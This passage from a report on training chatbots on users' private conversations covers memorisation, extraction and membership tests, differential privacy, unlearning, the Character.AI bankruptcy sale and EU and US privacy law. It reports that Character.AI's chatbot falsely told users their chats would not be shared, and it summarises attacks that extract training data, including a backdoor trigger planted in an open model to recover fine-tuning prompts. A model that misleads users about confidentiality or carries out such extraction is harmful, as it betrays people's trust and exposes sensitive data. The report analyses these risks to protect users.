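Suppose the reference model gives one of the widow's messages a probability of 10⁻²⁰ and the chatbot gives it 10⁻¹⁴. The score is 13.8. If messages that neither model was trained on usually score below 5, the chatbot was probably trained on hers. A user could use this test to challenge a company that denied training on their chat. But a successful test can also do harm. Showing that someone's messages were in a collection of conversations about suicide reveals something about that person, even if none of their words leak.

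These tests work poorly on pre-training data, where most texts appear about once among billions of others. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained many reference models to make their test as powerful as possible. In realistic conditions, a text from the training data still scored higher than one from outside it less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Such a test can detect leakage on average across many texts, but it can't prove that a company trained on one particular chat.

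### Memorisation in models tuned on conversations

Conversations usually enter training later, during fine-tuning, when developers use far less data and often train on it several times, both of which make memorisation more likely. Developers often reduce this risk by training the model to produce only the replies, not what the widow wrote, but a good reply to a grieving person tends to repeat her details.

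How much a model retains also depends on the stage of training. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) followed examples through fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. The model was much less likely to memorise examples used only for the reward model or reinforcement learning than examples used for fine-tuning. Examples memorised in fine-tuning usually stayed memorised after the later stages. The data were code, so the sizes of these effects may differ for conversations. The difference between stages makes sense for both, because a reward gives the model much less information about a text's wording than training it to reproduce the text does.

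If the same holds for chats, the risks depend on how the developer uses the widow's message. Using it as a prompt for reinforcement learning probably leaves few of her words in the model, but may teach the model what wins her approval. A fine-tuning example that includes her message is more likely to leave a recoverable copy.

In *Extracting Alignment Data in Open Models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) recovered material from these late stages, using openly available models whose training data were public. They gave each model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and let it write what came next. Many of the results closely resembled real training examples, including some used in reinforcement learning. The researchers compared the texts by meaning as well as wording, and estimated that comparing wording alone would miss at least nine tenths of the matches. This matters more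 for a life story than for a mathematics exercise, because a paraphrase that keeps the illness, the town and the school may identify the widow as surely as a quotation would.

Small companies face a further danger because they often build on a model somebody else has released. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025), by Zhexin Zhang and colleagues, tested an attack in which a dishonest developer hides a trigger in a model before releasing it, and another company then fine-tunes the model on its own data. Using only ordinary access to the finished product, the developer could recover up to 76.3% of 5,000 fine-tuning prompts word for word, and 94.9% in more favourable conditions. Those rates depend on the hidden trigger, so they are weak evidence about ordinary leakage, but they show that a model can store thousands of users' messages almost intact while appearing to work normally.

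### Filtering, and what it leaves behind

A model can't memorise text it wasn't trained on, so the simplest protection is to keep sensitive text out of the training data. A company can skip chats about health or self-harm, remove identifiers, drop near-duplicates and cap the number of chats per user. But a life story can identify someone even after names are removed, and a filter strict enough to remove life stories would also remove most of the conversations from which a chatbot could learn to handle grief.

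Companies can also filter out replies that match the training data word for word. This doesn't catch paraphrases, and a company that sells or publishes the model's weights can't make the next owner keep the filter.

### Differential privacy for a user with many chats

Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a trained model. Let M be a training method that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two sets of data that differ only in one person's contribution. The method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models:

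P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

In words, no result becomes much more likely because the widow took part. The parameter ε, called the privacy budget, sets how much "much" is, and δ is a tiny allowance for cases in which the limit fails. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that the widow's data were used, and then studies the model. Ignoring δ, the budget limits how sure the attacker can become:

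| ε | Largest factor, e^ε | The attacker's 50% can rise to at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |
| 20 | 485 million | Almost 100% |

These are worst cases, and models with a large ε often leak much less in practice. But the formal guarantee is weak when ε is about 8 or higher.

The usual method comes from *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, Chu and colleagues, 2016). At each training step, the software calculates how each example would change the weights, shrinks any change above a fixed size, adds the changes together and mixes in random noise. An unusual message therefore can't change the model much, and the noise hides most of the change it does make.

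The strength of the protection depends on what counts as one person's contribution. Developers often protect each example, which for a chatbot might mean a single conversation. If each conversation has a privacy budget (ε) of 0.1, a person with one conversation is very well protected, but for a person with k conversations the guarantee weakens to an ε of k × 0.1. Among the donors whose chat histories Zaman and Hoque studied, a fairly heavy user had about 200 conversations, which gives an ε of 20 and practically no guarantee. The allowance δ also grows with the number of conversations. The widow, who writes every night and keeps returning to the same loss, would be among the least protected people on the service.

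The remedy is to apply the privacy guarantee to each user instead of each conversation. A company can train on at most 20 conversations per person, which keeps ε at 2 in this example, or group all of a person's data and limit its combined effect on the model's weights. Users therefore have reason to ask a company that advertises differential privacy what its ε is and whether it applies to a conversation or a person. A company that has cut the link between chats and accounts will struggle to offer a per-user guarantee, because it no longer knows which conversations belong to the same person.

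Google trained *VaultGemma* (2025), a model with a billion weights, from scratch with ε at most 2. Google found no detectable memorisation when it prompted the model with passages from the training data, but the model performed only about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. The privacy guarantee covers single stretches of 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words), so it doesn't extend to a fact that appears in many of them. Adding noise only during fine-tuning reduces performance less, because the model has already learned its language from public text. Fine-tuning is also the stage where private chats are usually used.

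Like removing names, differential privacy would do little to stop a chatbot from learning to flatter lonely people, because it hides individuals but lets a model learn patterns common to a large group. The noise it adds may obscure patterns found in only a handful of users, whether harmful or helpful. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov found in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) that accuracy fell most for groups with little data.

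### Unlearning

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. The only sure way is to retrain it without that data, which for a large model is far too expensive to do whenever somebody deletes a chat. A company can avoid full retraining by keeping private chats out of pre-training and using them only in fine-tuning and later stages. It can then go back to the base model and repeat those cheaper stages without the deleted chats. Companies release new versions every few months anyway, so they could honour deletions in batches. They would also have to discard any reward model examples and generated replies that came from the deleted chats.

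Approximate methods try to avoid retraining. A common one continues training the existing model with a loss such as:

L = L(keep) − λ × L(forget)

Because of the minus sign, training makes the model worse at predicting the text it should forget, while the first term protects its other abilities. The number λ sets the balance. If λ is too small, the model can still reproduce the text, and if it is too large, the model's ordinary writing gets worse.

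Methods for removing text from a trained model have a poor record. *MUSE* (2024), by Weijia Shi and colleagues, tested eight of them on models with seven billion weights. Most could stop a model from reciting the unwanted text, but only one avoided revealing whether the text had been in the training data, partly because unusually poor predictions of a passage are a sign that someone tried to remove it. The methods also damaged the models' general abilities and worked badly for repeated removal requests, which a service with millions of users would receive constantly.

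Text supposedly removed from a model can also come back. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities left an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge in place. Storing the weights with fewer digits, a routine step that makes a model cheaper to run, raised the figure to 83%. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding them undid most of its effect. A company that wants to show it has removed somebody's chats should therefore test the model in the form it will run in, and ideally compare it with a model that was never trained on them.

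### Orders to destroy a model

Regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete models as well as data. A model deletion order requires a company to destroy a model it built with data it obtained or used unlawfully. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used this remedy in several settlements, two of which resemble the dispute over chatbots.

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about when it applied face recognition to their pictures, used some of those pictures to develop face recognition technology it offered to other businesses, and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. A 2021 settlement required the company to delete those photos, along with the face data of users who hadn't clearly agreed, and to destroy the models and algorithms it had developed from users' photos.

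The other case concerned Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children as young as eight, which belonged to WW International, formerly Weight Watchers. The FTC alleged that Kurbo collected data from children under 13 without properly notifying parents or getting their consent, and that its sign-up process encouraged younger children to claim to be 13. In 2022 the companies agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the children's data and destroy any models or algorithms built with that data.

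Deleting a model takes away what the company gained by breaking the law, which deleting only the data does not. The regulator also doesn't need to establish how much the model has memorised, because the order applies whether or not anyone can extract a photo from it. But deleting a whole chatbot would also destroy what it learned from other text. Everalbum's face recognition depended on faces, whereas a chatbot learns most of its language from public text and a small part of its behaviour from chats. A regulator could order the company to destroy only the versions trained on the chats and let it keep the base model, provided the company's records show which versions those are. Both companies agreed to their orders, so neither case tested the limits of the remedy in court.

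### Character.AI's training and Kentucky's complaint

Character.AI also trains its models on users' chats. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, reports that the company states this in its training disclosure and adds that the data it processes and filters may contain personal information. We can't tell from this what the training rewards.

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued the company behind Character.AI and its two founders on 8 January 2026. His *Complaint* (2026) calls Character.AI a defective product that exploits "the developmental vulnerabilities of children and other susceptible users". It describes characters that call themselves therapists, psychologists and doctors and give minors mental health advice. The company stopped offering open-ended chats to users under 18 in November 2025, but according to the complaint,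 a child can still access them by entering a false date of birth.

According to MLex's *Kentucky AG's lawsuit over chatbot safety*, the state also alleges that the company did not disclose its use of children's data to train its model. In Jones's summary, the company failed to get verifiable parental consent for children under 13, then used minors' personal and emotional disclosures to improve the model. If Kentucky can prove this, the case looks much like Kurbo's, except that the data came from personal disclosures to a chatbot instead of records of meals and weight. A court would still need to establish which models were trained on which children's chats.

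### Twenty-one million accounts in a bankruptcy sale

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Chapter 11 of US bankruptcy law lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets. A court supervises any sale, and the buyer normally takes the assets free of earlier claims against the company.

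The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) describes the chat histories on offer, which come from more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. They include sexual conversations with children and adults, and conversations with "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Each chat is linked to the user's profile and IP address, and to a risk score if the company had flagged the user. If those scores mark people who wrote about harming themselves, whoever holds them has a list of vulnerable users. The company could use such a list to offer help, but a less scrupulous owner could use it to sell to people in distress.

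Users had reason to expect more privacy. The company's privacy policy stated that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". But *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the US Trustee, the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog, found the policy "ambiguous" and read it as suggesting that the company could sell at least some chats. The chatbot gave clearer but less accurate assurances. When users asked whether it would share their conversations, it answered "Not without your explicit permission" and described itself as a safe, confidential space. Users who believed that reply may have disclosed things they would have withheld from the company.

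Under American bankruptcy law, a company that told customers it wouldn't transfer their personal information can sell it only in a way that fits that policy, or after a consumer privacy ombudsman has reviewed the sale and the court has approved it. The ombudsman is an independent expert who advises the judge on how the sale would affect customers and which conditions might protect them, but who can't block it. The US Trustee appointed Lucy Thomson as ombudsman on 18 November. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that her review covers AI-related assets as well as accounts and chats, so she can consider the models too.

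### The contract and the states' objections

In October, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for any buyer of Character.ai and its data. The standard contract the company offered bidders on 5 November contained none of them, as Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*.

The first buyer to sign for the consumer app was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which offered $10 million. Its contract of 16 November added promises from Character.AI about users' consent, age checks and dealings with regulators. But Rijo (2026) explains in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that those promises end when the sale closes. The contract also requires a court order that moves the chats "without requiring any further consent of any third parties" and frees the buyer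 from liability for earlier conversations. The contract sets no privacy or safety rules for the buyer after the sale, so any lasting duties would have to come from the judge's order or from the laws that apply to every company.

By late November the coalition had grown to 42 attorneys general, who objected that the buyer could ignore the old privacy policy, refuse requests to delete data and pass the chats to a new owner without telling users or the court. They asked the court to leave out children's chats and other sensitive data, and to attach protections to the rest. Jones adds that the filing also asks the judge, Brendan Shannon, to exclude models trained on the sensitive data, and cites FTC orders to destroy models. Rijo (2026), in *What the therapist bot heard*, reports that the Consumer Federation of America warned the judge in a letter that advertising technology firms and data brokers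 could exploit the chats.

The states also objected to the bidder, a company formed in Delaware one day before Character.AI selected it. The judge approved it as the lead bidder after Character.AI disclosed that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, was backing it, according to Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*. The US Trustee and the ombudsman had withdrawn their own objections once they knew who was behind the bidder. The approval settled who could open the bidding, but not what the winner could do with the chats.

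### The winning bid and the company's reply

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid that the company valued on 2 December at over $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration", in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney separately won a non-exclusive, permanent licence to some of the company's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. Another bidder, Immersive Holdings, can buy the platform if the sale to Smirks and Pangs falls through.

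Character.AI denies that the deal is a sale of user data to a data buyer. The company says it is selling a working business, and that the data move with the platform so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. It also says that no accounts of users under 18, or data associated with them, will transfer, and that the buyer is committed to high standards of safety and privacy.

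The reply addresses part of the objection. Many users would presumably rather keep their characters than lose them overnight, and unlike a data broker, a buyer that runs the app has a reason to keep its users' trust. Leaving out minors' accounts also meets one of the states' main demands. But a chatbot's operator has another reason to want the chats, because it can use them to train the next version. Old conversations with a "therapist" character are valuable for that even if the buyer never shows them to an advertiser.

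The promise about minors also depends on the company knowing which users are minors. If a 15-year-old registered as an adult, which Kentucky alleges children can easily do, their account may be transferred with all the others. The company could reduce this problem by applying its age checks to old accounts and leaving out chats in which a user mentions being at school or gives an age under 18. Searching chats this way would miss some children and exclude some adults, such as teachers.

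The larger gap is that the announcement does not mention models trained on minors' chats. It lists the company's AI models among the assets that Smirks and Pangs will receive, and excludes only minors' accounts and the associated data. Jones argues that deleting minors' chats wouldn't prove that they were gone from the models, and wants the court to pause the sale until it knows how the company built the models. It remains unknown whether the company trained on what Sewell Setzer III wrote before he died by suicide at 14, after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot.

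The court could find out more without much delay. Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it had kept records showing, in material respects, where each model's training data came from and which consents and policies applied. The ombudsman or an outside expert could use these records to list the models trained on minors' chats. With both the chats and the models, the expert could also run strong extraction and membership tests. If the company destroys the minors' chats before these tests, nobody can use them to test the models, so the court might have an independent party keep a sealed copy until the tests are finished.

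A clean test would not resolve the states' point about benefit, because models that learned from children's conversations without valid consent may be worth more as a result, even if they can't reproduce any of the text. The court could exclude the affected versions from the sale, or allow the sale on the condition that the buyer retrains them within a fixed time. If Disney's licence covers any of the same models, the condition would also have to apply to Disney. European regulators can also order a company to delete a model in some cases of unlawful training.

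Neither sale was final on 5 December 2026. Both need approval from the bankruptcy court, which had moved its hearing from 3 and 4 December to 7 and 8 December. The company expects to complete the sales around the end of the month. Until then, adult users can export their data and delete their accounts.

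## What data protection law requires for training on chats

Whether a company may train on a user's chats depends largely on where the user lives. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers almost everything a company does with information about an identifiable person. The United States has no general law of this kind, so the rules vary with the state, the user's age and the type of company.

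Suppose the widow lives in France and tells the chatbot, "My doctor says it's depression. I haven't told my sister." The company wants to use the exchange to train its next model.

### A purpose and a legal basis

Under the GDPR's rule of purpose limitation, a company must name a specific purpose when it collects personal data and may not later use the data for an incompatible one. Chatbot companies receive users' messages in order to answer them, so they name training as a further purpose from the start. But in guidance from 2013, Europe's data protection authorities gave "improving users' experience" as an example of a purpose that is usually too vague. These authorities now work together in the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which expects developers to give details such as the type of model and what it is supposed to do (*Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, 2024).

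The company also needs a legal basis, and the realistic choices for training are consent and legitimate interests. Consent counts only if the user gives it freely, for a specific purpose and through a clear action. A switch already set to "On", like the one in Anthropic's 2025 pop-up, doesn't meet that standard. A company that relies on legitimate interests, as OpenAI does, doesn't have to ask users first, but it must let them object.

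To use this basis, a company must pass a three-part test. It must have a legitimate interest, it must need the personal data to pursue that interest, and the users' interests and rights must not outweigh it.

A legitimate interest is easier to show than necessity, because the EDPB gives developing a chatbot to assist users as an example of one. Training on the widow's message is unnecessary if a less intrusive method would work as well. Clinicians can write example replies, as they did for OpenAI, and volunteers can donate their chats. The company could answer that such examples miss how real people describe their troubles. To settle this, an authority would need to know how much worse the model gets without private chats, which only the company can measure.

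The balance of interests depends heavily on what the widow could reasonably expect. According to the EDPB, mentioning training in the privacy policy isn't enough to make users expect it. Authorities should also consider how much data the company has about each person, whether the person is a child or otherwise vulnerable, and whether the company will use the data to change the service for one user or for everyone. The widow's nightly chats count against the company on all these points.

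The company can improve its position with safeguards that go beyond its legal duties. The EDPB suggests an unconditional opt-out before training begins, a wider right to deletion, and a waiting period between collecting data and using it. The waiting period would help the widow if her opt-out also covered messages collected but not yet used. She could then opt out the morning after a bad night and keep that night's messages out of training.

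Courts have differed on whether companies can rely on legitimate interests to use people's data. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that product improvement could be a legitimate interest, but doubted that it could outweigh users' rights, given the scale of Meta's data collection and how little users could expect it. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts, and accepted legitimate interests as the legal basis. The widow never published her message, so the Cologne ruling gives limited help to a company that wants to train on it.

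### Why a diagnosis changes the answer

If the widow had asked for a soup recipe, the company would probably pass the test, provided she could easily opt out. A diagnosis of depression is health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly. In 2024 the Court of Justice held that even an online order for pharmacy-only medicines is health data.

Companies may process health data only if one of a short list of exceptions applies, and legitimate interests are not on that list. One exception covers information that people have clearly made public themselves, which doesn't include private chats. For a commercial chatbot, the main remaining exception is explicit consent. On a strict reading, the company therefore can't train on the widow's message unless she has explicitly agreed.

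As the EDPB recalls, the Court of Justice has ruled that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time of collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole collection under the ban. Filtering chat logs before training doesn't fully solve this problem, because filters miss some sensitive messages. Roughly one in 200 of the messages that Zaman and Garimella's donors shared revealed something about mental health. At that rate, a million messages would include 5,000 like these, and a filter that caught 95% of them would leave 250 in the training data.

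The EDPB's main guidance on AI models excludes health data, so it doesn't settle the hardest legal problem with emotional chats. Even on the topics it covers, the opinion leaves much to national authorities. Lölfing, in *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, counts 16 uses of "case by case" and 161 of "may" or "might", and expects the authorities to reach different conclusions.

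### Objection, erasure and models built on unlawful data

If a company relies on legitimate interests, the widow can object for reasons related to her situation, and depression after a bereavement is surely one. The company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. OpenAI goes further by letting her switch off training without giving a reason.

OpenAI's opt-out doesn't cover replies that users rate. This exception is harder to defend, because a user's thumbs up for a comforting reply is hardly explicit consent to train on her diagnosis.

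She can also demand erasure if her objection succeeds or if the company had no right to use the data. Erasure is fairly simple for the log and for any training copy the company can still link to her. The right covers the model only if its weights contain her personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model contains none. The EDPB disagreed, saying that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's weights and that authorities have to examine each model. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's data from it, or of getting the data through ordinary questions, is insignificant. Developers therefore have a legal reason to run researchers' extraction and membership tests.

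If a company trained a model unlawfully, an authority can fine it or order it to erase the data concerned. Where that isn't possible, the authority can order the erasure of the whole dataset or of the model, if this is proportionate. The EDPB also considered whether anyone may go on using such a model:

| Situation | The EDPB's view of later use |
|---|---|
| The company that trained the model runs it, and it still contains personal data | The unlawful training counts against the company if it relies on legitimate interests to run the model |
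| Another company runs such a model | That company should have checked where the data came from and whether an authority or court had found a breach |
| The model contains no personal data | The GDPR doesn't apply to running the model, so the unlawful training shouldn't affect it |

A buyer of Character.AI's models would have to make the check in the second row before using them to serve people in Europe. The third row leaves a gap, because a chatbot can learn how to keep lonely people talking without retaining any sentence they wrote. An authority could still act against the company that trained the model unlawfully, but if that company can prove that the model is anonymous, the breach is not a reason under the GDPR to stop people using it.

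### The Digital Omnibus

These rules may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. It would add an article to the GDPR stating that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI.

In April 2026 Cyprus, then chairing the member states' negotiations in the Council of the EU, suggested dropping this article. According to the Council of the EU's *Explanatory note accompanying the Presidency compromise text* (2026), data protection authorities had already confirmed that AI developers could use this basis, so the article would add nothing. But the position announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) on 21 October, under Ireland's chairmanship, restores it as Article 88 bis.

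People disagree about how much the article would change. In noyb's *AI* (2026), the privacy campaigner Max Schrems calls it "a digital expropriation of Europeans". His organisation, noyb, argues that the law would assume a company's interest in AI outweighs people's rights, even for chats written decades ago, and that the safeguards the article mentions, including the right to object, would apply even without it. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) interprets the article as still requiring companies to weigh their interests against users' interests, because that is part of the legal basis it refers to. This reading seems more natural, but noyb is right that the article adds little protection. An authority might find it harder to reject a company's reasons for training once the law names AI development as a use of this basis.

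The proposed exception for health data matters more to the widow. According to KIberblick, it would allow such data in training data only if the company had not set out to collect it. A company that found any would have to delete it or, if that were technically impossible, keep it out of the model's replies and away from third parties. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that a draft from May would also have excluded data collected through prompts from the exception, and so everything the widow types. KIberblick's summary of the October text doesn't mention this limit, so it may have been dropped.

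If the exception covers only incidental data, a company that searches its logs for messages about depression so that it can answer them better would need explicit consent, because it is collecting health data on purpose, even though a company that never searches could train without that consent on any health data its filters missed.

None of this is law yet. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, and the European Parliament is expected to agree on its own position in February 2027 (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). In early October the Parliament's camps were still far apart (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). The final negotiations can start only after the Parliament has agreed on its position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

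### What Italy decided about Replika and OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has acted against chatbot companies more often than most. In February 2023 it ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million. The Garante found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for its processing, had an inadequate privacy policy and had no way of checking users' ages, although Luka claimed to exclude minors. The Garante opened a separate investigation into how Luka trained the model, including which data it used. Neither the outcome of that investigation nor any court ruling on the fine appears to be public.

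The case against OpenAI dealt with training more directly. The Garante opened it after press reports of a technical fault in ChatGPT on 20 March 2023 (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755*, 2024). It concluded that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis (Lewis Silkin, *OpenAI faces €15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again*, 2025). It also found that OpenAI had broken other provisions, including those on accuracy, children's consent, informing users and reporting data breaches (Chiara, 2025). The Garante fined the company €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign.

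A Rome court suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) reports that the grounds were procedural. Under the GDPR, one national authority takes the lead on a company that operates across the EU, usually the authority in the country where the company has its main European base. Ireland's authority had become the lead for OpenAI, according to *OpenAI's €15M ChatGPT fine, annulled in 2026*. The court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026), so the annulment doesn't mean that the training was lawful. The Irish authority could still consider the matter.

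The Garante also fined the company behind Character.AI €158,000 in July 2026. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*, the Garante found faults in the information given to users, the protection of minors and the age checks. The company had also been late in assessing the risks of its data processing and in appointing an EU representative, which companies without a base in the EU need. The announcement did not mention training on chats. No European authority appears to have a decision in force on whether a company may train a chatbot on private conversations without consent.

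### The same message in the United States

If the widow lived in the United States, the main federal law on medical confidentiality usually wouldn't protect the sentence about her diagnosis that she typed into her own ChatGPT account. That law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), applies to health insurers, most healthcare providers and the companies that handle patient data for them. OpenAI is not treating her or working for anyone who is. HIPAA would protect the same sentence if she sent it to her doctor through a clinic's website.

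California has narrowed this gap slightly. Since 2023, its medical confidentiality law has covered apps and websites that market themselves as mental health services and collect mental health information to provide those services. A general chatbot normally doesn't fit that description, even if many people use it as a therapist.

The California Consumer Privacy Act requires larger companies, whatever they sell, to limit their use of personal information to what is reasonably necessary and proportionate for the purpose they collected it for, or for another disclosed purpose that fits the context. Users can also tell a company to limit its use of sensitive information, including health information. This right may not let them refuse training, because it has an exception for work to "improve, upgrade, or enhance" the company's own service, which is much how companies describe training. The limit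 also doesn't apply if the company isn't trying to infer anything about the user. The widow can ask for her chats to be deleted, and a 2024 amendment made clear that personal information can exist inside an AI system that is able to output it. She can therefore argue that her request extends to the model, though the amendment doesn't specify how a company should delete one person's data from a model's weights.

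Since January 2026, a separate California law has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the datasets they used for training, including where the data came from, whether it contains personal information and how they processed it. From a good summary, the widow could learn that a model was trained on users' chats, but not whether hers were among them. The law also doesn't require developers to disclose what the training rewarded.

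Washington State's My Health My Data Act may give the widow the most protection. It covers health information outside HIPAA, including mental health information and inferences about it. A company needs consent to process such information for anything beyond the service the user asked for, and can't get that consent through general terms of use or a deceptive design. Training a model goes beyond the reply the widow asked for, so the company would probably need her consent to train on her message if it can still link the message to her. Users can sue under this law.

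Some states have rules specifically for mental health chatbots. Utah's 2025 law bars their suppliers, with narrow exceptions, from selling or sharing users' messages and identifiable health information. It also bars them from using messages to choose which ads a person sees. The law applies if the supplier presents the chatbot as able to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, or if a reasonable person would believe that it can. It doesn't stop the supplier from training its own model on the messages, so the chatbot could still learn from users' replies what keeps them talking.

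### Children, and the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The rules are stricter if the user is under 13. The federal children's privacy rule requires an online service to get a parent's verifiable consent before it collects a child's personal information, if the service is aimed at young children or knows the user is under 13. The FTC amended the rule in 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. A service must now get separate parental consent before it discloses a child's information to another company, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC said that disclosing the information to train AI is not integral.

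This separate consent covers only disclosure to others. If a company trains its own chatbot on children's chats, a parent may have to accept the training for the child to use the service. The amended rule does forbid companies to keep children's information indefinitely, even for possible use in a future model. Amazon had already agreed in 2023 to pay $25 million over FTC allegations that included keeping children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely, partly to improve its speech recognition. The rule covers only children under 13, so it doesn't protect a 13-year-old who tells a chatbot about depression.

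In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into chatbots that act as companions. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from user engagement, how they test for harm before and after release, and how they use or share what people write. These topics are much more closely related to what chatbots are rewarded for in training than those in the usual privacy case. The FTC can demand such information without accusing a company of anything, and it can use what it learns in later enforcement. It does not appear to have published any findings yet. Its comparable inquiry into social media and video companies began in December 2020 and produced a report in September 2024, so this one could also take years.

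### Whether data rules can reach the reward

The main criticism of relying on data protection law is that it controls whether a company may use a chat, but not what the company uses it to teach the chatbot. Suppose a company asks a widow for explicit consent, describes the training honestly, removes her name and deletes everything on request. If it then rewards the model for every reply that keeps a user writing, it may have followed every familiar privacy rule and still have built a chatbot that makes it hard for lonely people to end a conversation.

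Defenders of the GDPR can answer that its rules on purpose limitation and fairness go further than this. "Improving our service" and "making people stay longer" are different purposes, and a company that announces the first while pursuing the second has misled its users. The EDPB describes processing as unfair if it is unjustifiably detrimental, unexpected or misleading to the person concerned. It also wants authorities to consider risks to vulnerable people's mental health, and any controls against manipulative chatbots, when they weigh a company's interests against users' rights. An interest must also be lawful, so a company can't rely on an interest in manipulation that the EU's AI Act forbids.

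This answer is convincing in theory. It also covers people whose chats the company never used for training, because the chatbot processes their personal data whenever they talk to it. If another widow uses the new version next year, the company must treat her fairly too.

The argument is almost untested. The Garante's published findings against Replika, OpenAI and Character.AI mostly concern legal bases, privacy notices, risk assessments and age checks, which an authority can examine without understanding how a reward model works. To judge fairness, an authority would need to know which user reactions the company rewards, how much each counts, and how the new version treats people who mention depression or loneliness. The GDPR lets authorities demand this information. It also requires companies to assess the risks before any processing likely to endanger people's rights, which surely includes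 training on large numbers of conversations about mental health. An authority could insist that the assessment describe the reward and report results separately for vulnerable users.

Data protection law places fewer limits on companies that train chatbots without users' chats. A developer could hire people to write invented conversations, pay others to choose the most engaging replies, and train on the results. The GDPR's rules on health data, objection and erasure would give the widow no say in that training, because none of the data would be hers. An authority could still find that the finished chatbot treats her unfairly when she uses it, but it would have to prove this from the chatbot's behaviour.

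## Design limits proposed to protect vulnerable users

Data protection law leaves most decisions about what a chatbot learns from a conversation to the company that runs it. Lawmakers, researchers and some of the companies have proposed more direct limits on which chats enter training, what behaviour training rewards, how chatbots are tested before release and what the finished product can do. Legislators have mostly limited the finished product, usually to protect children. Hardly anyone has adopted limits on what training rewards, although this has the most influence on whether a chatbot learns to please lonely people at their expense.

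### Which chats enter training

King and colleagues want companies to train only on the chats of people who opt in. Since 15 July 2026, China has required companies that offer humanlike companionship to get separate consent before training on sensitive personal information in users' chats, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). An earlier draft required consent for all chats, which Carnegie Endowment (2026) considered the draft's most burdensome operating requirement. Nearly all Chinese consumer AI products train on users' data by default and let people opt out, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* Under the final rules, a company would probably need the widow's consent to train on her diagnosis, but not on her remark about the quiet house.

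Opt-in consent protects privacy, but it could make the training data less representative. As a hypothetical example, suppose 2% of users are strongly attached to the chatbot. If 20% of them agree to share their chats and only 5% of other users do, attached users make up about 7.5% of the people in the data. A company that rewarded engagement in training would then learn disproportionately from the users it could most easily harm.

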